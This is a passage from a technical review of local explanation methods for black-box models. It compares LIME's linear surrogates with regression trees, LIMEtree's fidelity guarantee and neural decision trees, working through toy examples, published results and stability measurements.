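A regression tree sorts rows by a series of conditions, such as "$x_1$ is at least 5", until each row reaches an end point called a leaf. The tree's output for a leaf is the average black-box output of the sampled rows that end there. To build the tree, the fitting algorithm tries every feature $j$ and threshold $t$, and keeps the pair with the smallest squared error:

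$$\sum_{i:\,x_{ij}<t}(y_i-\bar y_{\text{below}})^2+\sum_{i:\,x_{ij}\ge t}(y_i-\bar y_{\text{above}})^2.$$

Here $y_i$ is the black box's output for row $i$, and the two averages are taken over the rows below and above the threshold. The algorithm then splits each group in the same way until the tree reaches a size limit. The black box's outputs determine the thresholds, so the edges tend to fall where the output changes, whereas the edges of quartile bins depend only on how the data are spread.

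In the one-feature example, the black box outputs 1 for values of 5 or more and 0 for smaller values. A tree with one split puts its threshold midway between the largest sampled value with output 0 and the smallest with output 1. It therefore gives 0 for the value 4 and 1 for 6, although tabular LIME gives both values the same explanation. With 100 samples drawn uniformly from 0 to 10, the threshold has a standard deviation of about 0.07 around 5. Using ten times as many samples would reduce this standard deviation tenfold, but would reduce a coefficient's only about threefold.

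A decision tree needs three leaves for the two-feature example, where the output is 1 only if both values are at least 5. It splits at 5 on one feature, then at 5 on the other. This tree avoids the errors from merging values and bins, and the error of a linear surrogate, which cannot require both conditions at once. The only randomness left is in which rows the explainer samples.

Trees do worse when the boundary is diagonal, because each split uses only one feature. Suppose the black box outputs 1 when $x_1+x_2$ is at least 10. A tree that divides the square into ten columns, each with its own threshold, has 20 leaves and still misclassifies 2.5% of the area. A linear classifier fitted to the original values could describe the boundary exactly with three numbers.

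### The two-moons example

Sokol and colleagues illustrate the advantage of a tree on two moons, a synthetic data set of 1,000 points in which two classes form interlocking crescents. The black box is a random forest that outputs the probability of the blue class. They picked a point near a complicated part of the decision boundary and fitted both a linear surrogate and a tree to the original coordinates.

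The linear surrogate gave the horizontal feature a weight of −1.10 and the vertical feature 0.69. Its output changes steadily in one direction, so it put part of the red crescent on the blue side. It can also output "probabilities" below 0 or above 1, which a tree cannot do because it averages real outputs. The tree followed the boundary more closely and gave readable rules:

- The class is blue if the horizontal value is at most 0.265 or the vertical value is above 0.609.
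- The class is red if the vertical value is at most 0.609 and the horizontal value is between 0.295 and 0.528.

These rules leave some points uncovered, such as those in a narrow strip between 0.265 and 0.295. But the ranges come from the black box's behaviour near the explained point, and nobody had to choose them in advance.

Sokol and colleagues compare the surrogates by eye at one carefully chosen point. The linear surrogate also ran without bins, so neither method mapped anything back to the original input. The tree therefore fits better because of its shape, and the example does not measure how much stability an explainer gains by avoiding the random draw.

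### Quartile bins against tree leaves

Sokol and Flach tested tree-learnt cells on four real data sets: wine varieties, breast cancer diagnoses, Boston house prices and diabetes progression. They measured how uniform the target values were within each cell. For classes, they used the Gini impurity, $\sum_c p_c(1-p_c)$, where $p_c$ is the share of class $c$ in the cell. A cell with a single class scores 0, and a cell split 80 to 20 between two classes scores 0.32. For numerical targets, they used the variance within the cell. The overall score is the average across cells, weighted by the number of rows in each.

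Each method had a global version, which used the whole data set, and a local version, which used only nearby rows. A row counted as nearby if its distance from the explained row was at most 30% of the largest distance between any two rows.

Trees produced purer cells than quartile binning did, and far fewer of them. The next table shows, for the two data sets with numerical targets, how many leaves a tree needed to exceed the purity of the quartile cells before binarisation.

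| Data set | Version | Quartile cells in use | Leaves needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| House prices, 506 rows | Global | 441 | 80 |
| House prices, 506 rows | Local | up to 337 | 64 |
| Diabetes, 442 rows | Global | 428 | 224 |
| Diabetes, 442 rows | Local | up to 245 | 112 |

Smaller trees were enough to beat the binarised version, which is the one that LIME's surrogate receives.

The comparison favours trees, because the fitting algorithm minimises the same quantity that the experiment measures, on the same rows, while the quartile method ignores the target values. Sokol and Flach still consider the comparison fair because the quartile method also has access to the whole data set. The diabetes results provide little evidence about either method, because nearly every row is alone in its quartile cell, where the impurity is automatically zero, and a tree with 224 leaves has about two rows in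 each. Scoring both methods on new rows would show whether the tree's cells capture a general pattern or only fit the original rows.

Sokol and Flach used the data sets' true labels in place of a black box's predictions and argue that this does not affect the experiment's validity. That is reasonable for the general conclusion that a tree can follow a labelling better than quartiles can, but the number of leaves needed may be different for a black box. Two patients with almost identical measurements can have very different outcomes, and a tree needs extra leaves to separate them, whereas a black box would often give both patients similar predictions. The experiment also did not fit surrogates on top of the cells or rerun any explanations, so it provides no evidence about stability.

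### Tree-learnt bins with a random backward mapping

Sokol and Flach overstate the novelty of bins informed by class predictions when they write that, to the best of their knowledge, such bins were absent from the explainability literature. Biecek (2019) released the first version of *localModel*, an R package, in April 2019, almost two years before Sokol and Flach submitted their paper. Biecek and Staniak (2021) describe the package as a variant of LIME whose interpretable inputs depend on the local behaviour of each feature. The ranges in the two-moons tree, also from 2019, were derived from a black box's predictions too.

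ModelOriented's *Methodology behind localModel package* explains how the package bins features. For each numerical feature, the package varies the value while keeping the other features as they are in the explained row, and records the black box's output. The resulting curve is a ceteris paribus ("other things being equal") profile. A tree with at most two levels of splits then cuts the profile into intervals. Values in the same interval as the explained value become 1, and all others become 0. For categorical features, a single split divides the categories into two groups.

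The package still needs a backward mapping because it samples binary vectors and fits a linear surrogate to them. For each 1 or 0, it randomly draws a value in the original data from the corresponding group. Learning the bins from the black box therefore does not remove the random draw, although it can make the draw harmless.

In the two-feature example, both profiles for the row (8, 8) jump from 0 to 1 at 5, so the bins are "below 5" and "5 or more". All rows that share a binary vector then get the same output, so it doesn't matter which one the package draws. For the row (3, 3), both profiles are flat because raising one value alone never changes the output. The tree therefore has nowhere to split, even though raising both values would change the prediction.

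A 0 can also merge ranges with different outputs, even if the bins follow the profile perfectly. If a profile is low, then medium, then high, and the explained value lies in the middle interval, a 0 covers both the low and high intervals, so random draws will give different outputs.

### LIMEtree's guarantee

*LIMEtree* fits a tree to the binary vectors and proves that, under certain conditions, some of its explanations match the black box exactly. One tree can also estimate the probabilities of several classes, so the explanations for different classes cannot contradict each other. After fitting the tree, the method corrects each leaf.

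1. Among the binary vectors that reach the leaf, take the one with the fewest zeros.
2. Map this vector back to an input.
3. Query the black box with that input.
4. Replace the leaf's value with the black box's output.

The first step always gives a single vector. If the path to a leaf requires the first and third of three features to be absent, both (0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) reach that leaf. The method takes (0, 1, 0), which keeps every feature that the path does not test.

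For example, suppose the review is "The food was not good" and the black box returns 1 if a review contains "good" without "not", and 0 otherwise. The tree has one split, on whether "not" is present. The leaf for reviews without "not" initially has the value 0.5, because half of them contain "good". The vector with the fewest zeros in that leaf maps back to "The food was good", for which the black box returns 1, so the method changes the leaf's value to 1. The explanation "without 'not', the score would be 1" is now true of the review.

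The correction makes the tree less accurate elsewhere. Reviews that lack both "not" and "good" score 0 but reach the same leaf. Over all 32 variations with equal weights, the mean squared error rises from 0.125 to 0.25.

#### Lemma 1 and its proof

Lemma 1 states that a tree can achieve full fidelity for explanations derived from its structure if the transformation to the interpretable representation is deterministic. It then describes the mapping as one-to-one. In the notation used so far, with $z'_t$ for the vector chosen for leaf $t$, the guarantee is

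$$g(z'_t)=f(h(z'_t))\quad\text{for every leaf }t.$$

If $h$ is deterministic, the guarantee follows almost immediately, because the method sets the left side to the output it has just received, and any later query for $z'_t$ sends the black box the same input. The proof also assumes that the black box always gives the same output for the same input.

A random backward mapping breaks this equality. In the one-feature example with the explained value 4, a 0 can map back to a value below 2 or above 7. The method might draw 8.5 and set the leaf to 1. If someone later checks the leaf and draws 1.2, the black box outputs 0. Two such draws give different outputs half the time, so the leaf is exact only for the row that the method queried.

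The lemma states its condition on the forward mapping $\varphi$, but the condition belongs on the backward mapping $h$. The forward mapping is deterministic for tables too, since each row has exactly one binary vector. The proof uses the condition $\varphi(h(z'))=z'$, which a random $h$ can meet while still returning rows with different outputs. The proof therefore also needs $h$ to return the same input every time for a given $z'$, which the lemma's one-to-one wording implies.

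The equality holds even if the mapping is not a bijection. Two vectors can share one input, as with the repeated word in "very very good", but each vector still has only one possible output. A random mapping would also be harmless if the black box gave the same output for every row the mapping could draw.

Choosing one fixed row for each vector would therefore restore the guarantee for tables, but only for those rows. If the fixed row for "outside 2 to 7" has the value 8.5, the leaf's output of 1 is exact for 8.5 and wrong for 1.2. For images, the guarantee likewise holds only for the particular colour used to cover a segment. A guarantee for every row would require the black box to give the same output for all rows that reach the same leaf.

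#### Why sampling rows first does not help

The correction needs one output for each leaf. An explainer that samples rows first may have stored no row for the required vector, or several rows with different outputs. When there are several, using one row's output makes the leaf exact only for that row, and using their average may make it exact for none of them.

#### Which explanations the guarantee covers

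The guarantee covers explanations that come from the tree's structure, namely counterfactuals and the rules along the tree's paths. A counterfactual describes a change to the input that would change the prediction, such as removing "not". The guarantee does not cover arbitrary what-if questions. In the three-feature example, the leaf is correct for (0, 1, 0) but may be wrong for (0, 0, 0).

To answer every such question exactly, the tree needs a separate leaf for each of the $2^d$ vectors, where $d$ is the number of interpretable features. *LIMEtree* proves this as a corollary, again for a deterministic mapping. Such a tree is in effect a complete table of the black box's outputs, and building it takes 256 queries for an image with eight segments and more than a million for one with 20.

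### Results for images and tables

The 2025 version of *LIMEtree* compares three kinds of tree with LIME. For images, it blacks out segments and queries every possible vector. For tables, it samples 10,000 rows around each explained row with mixup, which blends existing rows, and converts them into ones and zeros with quartile bins. LIME runs without feature selection, so it can use every feature.

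The next table gives the mean squared error for the most probable class. The percentages are the tree's depth as a share of the maximum.

| Data | LIME | Tree, 66% | Corrected tree | Complete tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 0.037 | 0.006 | 0.006 (75%) | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 images | 0.073 | 0.022 | 0.028 (75%) | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 0.033 | 0.006 | 0.007 (75%) | 0 |
| Wine table | 0.029 | 0.008 | 0.554 (100%) | 0.007 |
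| Forest cover table | 0.059 | 0.006 | 0.456 (100%) | 0.006 |

The complete tree has zero error on images by design, because it stores one answer for every vector. On tables, even the complete tree has some error, because rows with the same vector get different outputs. This error is direct evidence that sampling rows first does not restore full fidelity.

The uncorrected trees fitted better than LIME on all five data sets, but they are more complex than their depth percentages suggest. For an image with eight segments, a tree at about 66% of the maximum depth has five levels and up to 32 leaves, while a linear surrogate has nine numbers including the intercept.

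The correction greatly increased the error for tables. *LIMEtree* attributes this to the random mapping, because each vector corresponds to many rows. But randomness alone cannot explain such a large error. A leaf that holds the average output for a vector has an expected squared error equal to the variance of those outputs. If the corrected leaf instead held the output of one random row from the same distribution as the sample, its expected squared error would be twice that variance. For the wine data, this would raise the error from about 0.007 to 0.014, far below 0.554. Even always answering 0.5 would give an error of at most 0.25.

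The rows used for the correction must therefore have differed systematically from the rows in the sample, possibly because mixup creates rows close to real ones, whereas filling in each quartile bin separately can produce unusual combinations of values. Using stored mixup rows for the correction would separate this effect from the randomness of the draw.

Trees may also be harder to read. In a pilot study, eight people answered questions about how an image classifier would behave. They all rated LIME easy or very easy to use, and rated extracting explanations from the tree difficult or very difficult, yet they answered 25% more questions correctly with *LIMEtree* than with LIME. The study is too small to settle which explanation is more useful, but it suggests that people can misread a linear explanation without noticing.

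### Do trees themselves change from run to run?

A tree fitted on the original values avoids the random backward mapping, but a new sample of rows can still change its splits. The two-feature example is an extreme case. Splitting first on $x_1$ or first on $x_2$ reduces the error equally, so small differences between samples decide which feature comes first. For the row (3, 3), one run gives "the output is 0 because $x_1$ is below 5", and another gives the same explanation with $x_2$ in place of $x_1$. The reader sees different explanations even though both are true and the two trees have the same output everywhere.

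Thresholds can also move when the output changes gradually. If the output rises in a straight line from 0 to 10, a split at 4 removes only 4% less squared error than the best split, at 5. An ordinary sample can easily reverse this difference. The very precise threshold in the one-feature example depends on the black box's sharp jump.

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos measured this kind of variation in 2026. They compared a linear surrogate, an ordinary tree and a neural decision tree on eight tabular data sets, with a neural network as the black box. A neural decision tree starts as an ordinary tree rewritten as a small neural network. The method replaces each hard threshold with a gradual transition, using the function

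$$\sigma_\gamma(u)=\tanh(\gamma u),$$

where $u$ is the distance from the threshold and a larger $\gamma$ makes the transition sharper. It then adjusts all the thresholds and leaf values together to reduce the error. An ordinary tree's algorithm chooses one split at a time and never revises it.

To measure stability, they repeated each explanation with new random samples and computed the cosine similarity between the lists of feature importances. A value of 1 means the features have the same relative importance in both runs. The next table gives results for five of the data sets.

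| Data set | Stability: linear | Stability: tree | Stability: neural tree | $R^2$: linear | $R^2$: tree | $R^2$: neural tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California housing | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.973 | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 |
| Breast cancer | 0.997 | 0.986 | 0.991 | 0.527 | 0.686 | 0.785 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.980 | 0.961 | 0.816 | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 |
| Diabetes | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 |
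| Ames housing | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.990 | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 |

Ordinary trees were nearly as stable as linear surrogates on average, which weakens the objection. They also had a higher $R^2$ on six of the eight data sets, but linear surrogates fit better on diabetes and Ames housing.

Despite these averages, the trees did not always repeat their explanation and occasionally gave a very different one. On the breast cancer data, the tree's average similarity was 0.986 with a standard deviation of 0.103, while the linear surrogate's standard deviation was 0.003. Since no score can exceed 1, the tree's spread is possible only if at least one score was below about 0.3. Such occasional large changes would be expected when two candidate splits are nearly tied.

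Cosine similarity is also a lenient test. Feature importances in ordinary trees are never negative, so even unrelated lists of them can look similar. Two long, independent lists of importances spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a similarity of about 0.75. Cosine similarity also doesn't compare the trees' rules. In the two-feature example, one feature accounts for a third of the error reduction and the other for two thirds, and which gets the larger share depends on which comes first. Two trees that compute the same function but start with different features therefore have a similarity of 0.8.

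The neural tree fitted better than the ordinary tree on all eight data sets, but it was less stable on six of them, with the largest drop on handwritten digits. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos attribute its variation to random sampling, the network's starting values and an optimisation that can end at different solutions. A linear surrogate fitted by least squares does not have the last two. They also prove that a neural tree's explanations change smoothly with the input, but the proof assumes a fixed surrogate, so it does not cover this variation.

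They argue that lower stability does not mean the surrogate is worse, since a more flexible surrogate can pick up subtle patterns in each sample and some variation may help to find the most faithful explanation. This variation could be useful to someone who runs the method many times and compares the results, but a loan applicant who receives one explanation cannot tell whether another run would have named different features. Averaging the trees from several runs would reduce the variation but produce a forest, with no single set of rules for the applicant to read.
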